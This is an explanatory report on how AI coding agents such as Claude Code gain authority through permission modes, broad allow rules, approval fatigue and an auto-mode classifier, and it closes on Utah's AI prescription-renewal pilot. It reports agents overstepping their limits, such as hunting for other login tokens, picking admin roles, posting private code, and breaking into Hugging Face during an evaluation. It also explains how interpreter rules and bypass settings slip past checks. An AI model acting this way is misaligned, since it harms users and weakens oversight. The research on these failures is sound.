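In early tests, the classifier failed most often on this judgement about authorisation. Anthropic ran it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of them. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the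 user. The engineers wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

Finally, the programmer can choose the "bypassPermissions" mode, in which cleanup.py runs immediately. Deny rules still apply, and Claude Code still stops commands that it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk. Another setting, CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS, removes that protection. Anthropic advises people to bypass permissions only in an isolated environment without internet access, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer.

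### Why a rule for Python approves almost anything

The allow rule "Bash(python:*)" approves any command that begins with "python". Python is an interpreter, so it reads a program and carries out its instructions, but the rule does not check that program.

The program in cleanup.py might delete the test records, delete every file the programmer owns, or send saved passwords to a stranger's website. The rule allows all three because the command is the same. A Python program can also start other commands, including ones that aren't on the approved list. A deny rule for "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, may not block a Python program that does the same thing, because the rule applies to the text of the command.

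A standing order that names a drug and a dose limits what a nurse can do. An allow rule for Python limits an agent much less, because it lets the agent run any Python code, whoever wrote it. Even a rule that allows only the test command "npm test" is looser than it looks, because the project's files determine what that command runs, and the agent can edit them.

Claude Code suspends permission rules for interpreters and other very broad rules when the user enters auto mode, and restores them when the user leaves. Anthropic's engineers explain that otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. They admit that their list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

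### What the February study found

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual mode was still the default. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, so nobody approved individual actions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

This looks like trust growing with experience, and Anthropic interprets it that way, but it notes that some users may have just been changing the default settings to suit themselves. The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals changed. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have disliked prompts from the start.

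More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

The interruptions are some evidence that experienced users still oversaw the agent. A programmer who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns off the prompts, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent. Together, the two trends could mean that people moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Users also seem to check plans more closely than individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions.

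However, many interruptions have little to do with safety. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others the user already had enough help or had changed their mind about what they wanted. Interruptions also come after the agent has started work, which may be soon enough to redirect an hour of programming but not to stop a command that deletes a folder in a second. Nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns a person was watching.

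The study also measured how long the agent worked in each turn before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September and more than 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat from mid-January. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. It suggested that users were also trusting the agent more and giving it harder tasks.

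The later decline in duration could have happened without people taking authority back, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and new users tend to give the agent less freedom. Some people may also have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Duration is also a rough measure of authority, because an agent can work for an hour inside a strict sandbox or delete a database in one short turn.

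Anthropic's business customers also build their own agents on its models. In a sample of almost a million actions by these agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude made these judgements too and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

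### Allow rules and skipped checks

Anthropic reported in August that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that rate, it would reach 100% within about a year, so growth must slow at some point.

Many of these rules were very broad. The company says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had approved almost anything; in the second, about a quarter of all users had. Either way, many programmers had given the agent far more authority than a rule labelled "python" suggests, and some probably didn't realise it.

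Other users had removed checks in different ways. Anthropic found that 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The first figure combines two different choices, since "don't ask again" may cover only a harmless test. The second is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. It also doesn't separate people who bypassed checks inside an isolated container, as the company advises, from those who did so on a computer that stored passwords.

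These numbers can't be combined with February's to show a trend, because a session with full auto-approval is not the same as one that starts in bypass mode. The company also published them in an announcement where it argued that auto mode should replace manual prompts. Evidence that people were already avoiding the prompts, or approving 97% of them, supports that argument. The company also had a commercial reason to make the switch, since it reports in the same announcement that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Still, a count of the settings people use is better evidence than a survey that asks them how careful they are.

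### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the mode Claude Code normally starts in within about six months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the dates of its launch and its release to all users. The company's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) records its arrival on the big cloud services, and its changelog covers the later steps.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
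|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode launches as an optional preview on the Team plan |
| 1–5 June | Customers can use it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services |
| 10 July | It becomes available to all users, still as an option |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | It becomes the default for interactive sessions through outside cloud providers, or with usage reporting off |
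| 28 September | It becomes the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
| 29 September | It becomes the default for some unattended runs, in which nobody is present to answer a prompt |
| 16 October | Anthropic reverses the change for unattended runs |

Auto mode is therefore now the default for programmers using Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, whatever their plan or provider. The main exception in Anthropic's documentation is for organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, whose sessions start in Manual mode unless someone changes the setting. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode, and in those runs Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged approval in advance. On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the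 default in most of its other Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched.

Users who had already set a mode other than the default kept it, although Claude Code showed many of them a one-time prompt offering to switch. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

The new default widened the agent's authority for programmers who had been approving each command. Anthropic made that change knowingly, but the programmers whose files are at risk may not have chosen it. Claude Code showed a notice the first time a session started in auto mode because of the default. If a programmer ignored the notice, the agent gained authority without its user deciding to grant it, which is close to erosion.

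The same change narrowed the agent's authority for a programmer with an allow rule for Python, because the classifier now checks programs that used to run unchecked. Bypass mode has the fewest checks, and people who had made it their default kept it unless they agreed to switch.

Smaller changes that tighten or loosen permissions arrive every few days. In October and November, Anthropic made Claude Code ask before running a tool that checks Python code for errors, and before sending the user's email address over the network. On 9 November the company let add-ons called "mods" use tools without a prompt, even where the user had written a rule requiring one, though organisations' policies and deny rules still applied. Few users will read the log closely enough to notice such a change.

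Other coding agents have similar modes. OpenAI's Codex has "Auto-review" and "Full Access" modes, which Anthropic, a competitor, compared with its own auto and bypass modes. By default, the classifier stops Claude Code from launching another agent with approval of individual actions turned off, since the second agent could then do things that the first could not. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of running another company's agent with the option "--yes-always".

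### Agents that gather access across tools

An AI agent in an office can accumulate authority without anyone approving a risky command. Suppose a sales team connects an agent to its customer database so that it can write reports, and later connects it to email so that it can send them. Each connection seems reasonable, but together they let the agent send the whole customer list to someone outside the company. The person who approved the email connection may not have considered the agent's access to the database.

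Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why agents often have more access than a task needs. An agent can use only the tools and data it knows about, so developers often give it access to everything from the start. This breaks the principle of least privilege, the rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. It also makes mistakes and attacks more serious. A badly written travel tool, for example, might get the agent to hand over a passport number for a domestic flight.

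The usual ways of asking for permission don't work well for agents. A phone app can ask for access when someone installs it because its developer knows what it will need, but what an agent needs often becomes clear only during the task. Asking at each step avoids guessing but produces so many prompts that people tire of them. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to decide what data a personal assistant could share in various situations, and participants often allowed too much or too little. The researchers then trained a system that predicted each person's decisions correctly 85.1% of the time. Such a system would spare users many prompts but still get about one decision in seven wrong.

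Agents also look for extra access themselves when something blocks their work. Anthropic describes one case in which an agent couldn't log in to a service partway through a task, so it searched the computer's settings and files for other login tokens. In another, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked it. No attacker was involved in either case. The agents sought wider access because it was the easiest way to finish the job.

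*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 people responsible for computing and security, 70% of whom said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares said one had reached data it shouldn't have seen or started an action nobody had approved. Only 49% said they could see and audit everything an agent did.

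The 70% figure shows how common it is to widen AI's authority, but not how far organisations widen it. An organisation that lets an agent sort support tickets counts the same as one that lets it change live systems. Respondents also had to remember what they would have required a year before. Only about half could audit every action, so some may have missed unauthorised actions.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His industry sells protection against such problems, but the survey gives his claim some support. When respondents named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control.

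### Signs of retreat

Some organisations seem to have become more cautious about the riskiest permissions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked its readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents change live systems after passing automated tests, with no human review. Among respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents, 75% said in July 2026 that they already allowed some of these changes or were working to allow them within a year, compared with 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

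This evidence is weaker than the size of the change suggests. The two surveys had different respondents, who had chosen to take part. The August survey had only 140, and 16% of them worked for organisations without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Differences between the two groups might also explain the drop. The August group included more people with the final say on buying AI, but the figure fell among those buyers too, from 88% to 61%, so that difference doesn't explain it.

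The 56% also combines organisations that already allowed unreviewed changes (32%) with those only working towards allowing them (24%). The fall may therefore reflect abandoned plans more than withdrawn permissions. Hundreds of companies are more likely to have changed their plans within one month than to have rebuilt their systems.

The surveys reported by Plumb and Zorz can both be right, because an organisation may let agents do many things that needed approval a year ago and still require a person to review changes to live systems. Past failures may be one reason for requiring that review. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations tested AI before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests in the previous year and then failed in front of customers.

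## Do the same causes act on AI agents?

Overload affects the people who supervise AI agents much as it affects physicians who sign charts. Programmers often loosen an agent's limits before the official settings change. There is reasonable evidence that a good record leads people to give agents more authority, weak evidence that organisations copy each other, and almost no evidence on whether emergencies expand agents' authority. The power to decide what agents may do has also passed to new decision-makers, who are sometimes stricter than the previous ones.

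### Overload

The strongest evidence on overload comes from an experiment on Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

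The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

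People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. A user keeps the same right to refuse throughout the session, so her formal authority doesn't change, but the agent gains more of the real authority.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

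The study has other limits. Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. Each saw only one planted command, so the results show how often the group missed it but not how reliable any one person is. If the timing of the command wasn't random, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

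A smaller independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had a different result. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules about four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among the rule-writers than in the first group, and 14.5 points lower than in the second. People who answered every prompt therefore did at least about as well as those who relied on automated review. They may have stayed alert because they saw only 18 prompts and unwanted actions were common, whereas Anthropic's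 testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful, either. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who wrote the rules approved more of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and 15 ran automatically.

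Overload is still a well-supported cause in long coding sessions. Anthropic has reported it, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI company Perplexity also named approval fatigue as a core weakness.

Overload may also help explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan describes the whole job in plain language, while a programmer may see dozens of commands a day, some of which reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31.

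These rejection rates don't directly measure how carefully users review the agent's work, though. Most commands are probably harmless, so approving 97% of them could be right. A user may also reject a plan because she wants a different design. *Waypoint* (2026) describes another coding system whose users approved 82% of its plans, and cautions that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. It also reports that some people assume the agent will follow an approved plan and so check the finished code less.

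### Deference without fatigue

People also let agents make large decisions when there are few prompts to answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested whether experts still make the important choices when an agent does the work. Fifty analysts used Claude Code to estimate how much an advice programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

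The analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options, such as which measure of productivity to use. For each decision, the agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for one option, chosen by coin flip. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the experiment by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), KIberblick's German report on the study.

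The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Unlike the prompt experiment, this study could show that the agent held much of the real authority even though the analysts had a full right to choose, only a handful of decisions to make and relevant training. Asking people to approve plans instead of commands may therefore leave the agent in control of the plans too.

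The setting was artificial, because the researchers told the agent to take sides and used one task with invented data. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent wasn't making a mistake. But agents also favor some options without being told to. KIberblick reports that one such agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. That result is awkward for the company that published it, so there is less reason to suspect bias than in the prompt experiment.

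### Practice that runs ahead of the settings

The evidence for this cause is strong. Many Claude Code users had written broad allow rules or bypassed the permission prompts before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic cited these habits as a reason for the change. Idaho's first nurse practitioner law similarly recognised work that nurses were already doing. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

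Outside researchers have described the same habits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 reports in which users had approved actions automatically, and explains that they took the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". This widening is erosion when the user doesn't realise how much she has approved.

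However, the nurses were learning to diagnose while their role grew, whereas an agent doesn't become more skilled when a programmer clicks "always allow" to stop the prompts. The programmer is more like the physician who gradually stops opening charts. The new default also tightened the limits for people who had approved nearly everything, so here the formal rule partly corrected the practice.

### A safe record

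People grant more authority to agents that have served them well. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker because of experience or reputation. Anthropic also found that more experienced users used automatic approval more often. A programmer can reward an agent's good record immediately, whereas a pharmacist with a good record had to wait for legislators to act.

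It is harder to tell whether the record deserves that trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last. Meanwhile, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

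Reviewers might have learned that the agents were reliable, or they might have stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a backlog. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

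A record of finished work can also mislead. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an agent's help. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. An employer who counted only completed tasks would have given the agent more freedom in the cases where it needed more checking.

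### Precedent and emergencies

The evidence that precedent expands AI agents' authority is weak. Anthropic's announcement named companies that already used auto mode, including one that had made it the default for all 550 employees. Such examples probably reassure other companies, but they don't show that anyone widened an agent's permissions because of them. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that developers often copy "skills", which are files of instructions for agents, and mostly leave the limits on behaviour unchanged. This resembles Kansas copying Idaho's conditions for pharmacists, but copying can spread strict limits as easily as loose ones.

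There is no good evidence about permissions that people grant in an emergency and then keep. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure affects how closely practitioners oversee agents, so a programmer might well turn off permission prompts while fixing a failed website and forget to turn them back on. Researchers could measure how often this happens by recording which permissions change during service failures and checking the same settings a month later.

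### A more willing decision-maker

Auto mode moved the decision about each action from the user to a classifier. The classifier lets routine actions go ahead without asking the user, but in the tester experiment it blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the classifier is more permissive overall than users.

Setting the default is closer to what happened in Idaho, where legislators let a keen pharmacy board choose the drugs. Anthropic can change the default for most of its users and has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions. Users may be less eager to decide permissions in advance, since Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of their rules.

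### Agents that exceed their authority

Nurses and paralegals sometimes do more than the law allows, but AI agents overstep their limits often enough, and across enough users, that this counts as a separate cause of expanding authority. An agent's authority can widen in practice even when nobody has changed its permissions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authorisation in tests. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they defined what the user had asked for, what counted as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the user let the agent consult a programming forum but not post there. The agent solved the problem but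 also posted sensitive code from the user's account.

They ran each of the 286 tasks with four AI models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it), for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment did not block unauthorised actions, because being able to delete a file doesn't mean having permission to. Agents could also ask a simulated user for guidance. An AI judge then checked the runs for unauthorised actions, and its findings matched a human checker's on 97 of 100 runs.

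Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. Security measures aimed only at attackers would therefore miss much of the problem.

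Agents that asked the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents that ask may be more cautious anyway. The simulated user was also consistent, always available and never tired, unlike the people in Anthropic's experiment.

The researchers built the tasks from known failures and added pressures that might cause more, so these figures don't mean that agents overstep on a fifth of ordinary jobs. *SNARE* (2026) found such behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but the same caution applies because the test was designed to bring it out in coding agents. But Zhang and colleagues could also have missed some unauthorised actions, especially on longer jobs, because they counted only those they had listed in advance and stopped each run after about five minutes.

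Clear limits seem to help AI agents stay within their authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that Claude Code never overstepped in a set of tasks that stated what the user had authorised. When the researchers removed that statement from otherwise identical tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of them.

Overstepping can also make an agent's record look safer than it is. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 1,209 of the 6,327 runs that finished the job included an unauthorised action. A user who looked only at the result would have counted these runs as successes. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a much more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

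### How agents differ from the professions

Permissions for agents change much faster than professionals' scope of practice. Colorado granted nurse practitioners full practice authority 45 years after it began training them, while auto mode went from optional preview to default on several plans in less than five months. That leaves little time to gather good evidence before permissions expand. But speed also makes mistakes easier to reverse. Anthropic withdrew auto mode as the default for unattended runs after only 17 days.

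Changing one default setting can also alter the authority of many agents at once. Nurse practitioners needed a separate law in each state, which was slow but let researchers compare states. If every user gets the same new default on the same day, researchers have no comparison group. A mistake would reach every user, but so would a correction. A company can keep some of the advantages of state-by-state change by releasing a new default to different groups at different times and publishing the results.

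No rival profession defends the work that AI agents take over, whereas Wisconsin's physicians delayed nurses' independence by three years and obtained stricter conditions. A programmer whose agent stops asking for approval usually saves time, and the company that makes the agent gains a more useful product, so neither has much reason to object. Without a rival profession, there is less self-interested obstruction, but there are also fewer opponents with the money and motivation to look for harm. Rival AI companies only partly fill that role. In its announcement, Anthropic published a test in which OpenAI's coding agent did worse at resisting planted instructions, but both companies offer modes that replace a person's approval with automated review.

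An AI agent's permissions are easy to take back, which should make it safer to try wider ones. A Claude Code user can change modes with a keyboard shortcut, whereas taking authority back from a licensed profession usually requires a new law. But people rarely seem to revisit their settings. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public code repositories and found that 58% had never changed since someone added them. This is only a rough guide to how often people revisit permissions, because the files covered all kinds of instructions and some were new. Taking back a permission also doesn't restore files the agent has already deleted.

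Finally, users' trust in an older model can carry over to a new one. A nurse's replacement needs their own licence, but an allow rule belongs to the user's settings, so it still applies after the company replaces the model. The new model may well be more reliable, but the old one's record isn't evidence of that. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the rate of overstepping varied from 15.4% to 23.7% between models. It also varied between harnesses for the same model, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in 13.5% of runs in one and 18.9% in another. A software update could therefore change the risk considerably without changing the permission. Of the five differences, this one adds most clearly to erosion, because the user never made a decision about the new model.

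### Is a better check erosion?

Replacing a tired reviewer with a more reliable classifier could be called an improvement rather than erosion. On safety, that is largely right. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 116. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands to do as much damage. That could happen if people gave it much longer and riskier jobs, but the margin is wide.

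Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own modes and an AI model graded the harm. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

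Agents can also improve the work. In Anthropic's study of analysts, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The analysts who gave up much of their real authority probably produced better work.

But erosion can occur even when the result is good, because it depends on who made the decision. A programmer who never notices the new default has lost some oversight even if her files are safer, and she may later give the agent access to something valuable because she believes it will still ask her first.

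The comparison with tired reviewers also leaves out other ways to protect users. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent evidence that it resists attacks. He doubts that any classifier could detect, for example, a malicious software package containing instructions for the agent to download another package as part of an ordinary test. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. This protection would work just as well after 50 prompts, though it would also prevent agents from doing some of the jobs people want them to do.

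Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode could make that easier by giving them fewer prompts. But Yan's participants approved more unwanted actions even with fewer prompts, so reviewers would also need enough time and information to judge each change.

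## What happened when an AI system was allowed to renew prescriptions?

In December 2025 an AI system called Doctronic began handling prescription renewals in Utah, a task that state law reserves for licensed professionals. In early results, the company's physicians approved most of the renewals the system recommended. Utah plans to check the system less and less over time. In April 2026 most members of the state's medical board asked for the programme to stop.

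### A temporary exemption

A 2024 law, Senate Bill 149, created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it temporarily exempt companies from particular state rules. The agency that regulates the industry must agree, which for health care usually means the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an exemption lasts up to 12 months, can be extended, and is mainly meant to find out whether the state should change the rule. California's health workforce pilots work in much the same way but test people instead of AI systems.

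The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Although it is titled a draft, the company and both agencies signed it in October 2025. The division agrees not to treat the system's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agrees not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on them, provided she has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

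The promise about named prescribers is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which says that a licensed physician's name on every renewal puts an accountable practitioner behind it, and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". Once the system issues renewals on its own, a physician could be the named prescriber on hundreds she has never read, and the division has agreed not to discipline her for that. The system would have the real authority over those prescriptions, and hers would be only formal.

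Utah can waive only its own rules, but the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees some medical software. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

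### What the system may do

The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database of medication records. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. It refers the patient to a physician if the case is complex, the information conflicts or something raises a safety concern. Patients and pharmacists can also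 ask for a physician to review any renewal.

The service costs $4 per refill, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The doctor who prescribed the drug gets no alert. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it sends refill data to Surescripts.

### Three phases of supervision

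Under the agreement, a physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. This phased review resembles the supervised hours that many states require of new nurse practitioners, but is measured in patients instead of hours.

Other accounts give different numbers. The company told Fierce Healthcare it would check 10% of cases in the second phase, which is closer to the agreement's third phase. MedBound Times reported in January that the first phase covered 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement didn't say this, but the office has since changed the terms. Its FAQ says each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

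The change could make the first phase much longer. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the office uses those as its groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list finishes the first phase. Commonly prescribed blood pressure drugs might finish it long before eye drops do.

The agreement's main weakness is that it requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with the system but sets no minimum rate of agreement. The office can still refuse to let the pilot advance, but it will decide what counts as success only after seeing the results.

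### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review each recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. Overall, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one physician. Physicians thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

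For every 100 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What the system did | What physicians decided | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Referred the patient | The referral was appropriate | 19 |
| Referred the patient | The referral was overly cautious | 9 |

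The 91% agreement rate is a fairer measure of the system than the 97% rate, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved. The second review could therefore raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 66 renewals that the first approved, they might have questioned some of them.

The reviewing physicians were employed or contracted by Doctronic, which gives them a possible reason to be lenient. They also judged each case on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem its questions didn't cover. The state has begun an independent review. A good one would include some renewals that a physician ought to refuse, to test whether the reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

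The percentages were published without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 97% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from about 92% to 99%, but with 1,000 renewals, the range would be about 96% to 98%.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The company rated the system's disagreements with physicians as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found ways someone might misuse the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the system benefited patients. Physicians were checking every renewal during this period, so these results can't show how safe the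 system would be without their review.

### The medical board asks for a halt

The programme had been running for some weeks when the state announced it on 6 January 2026, according to Deseret News (2026). Eleven of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the programme immediately.

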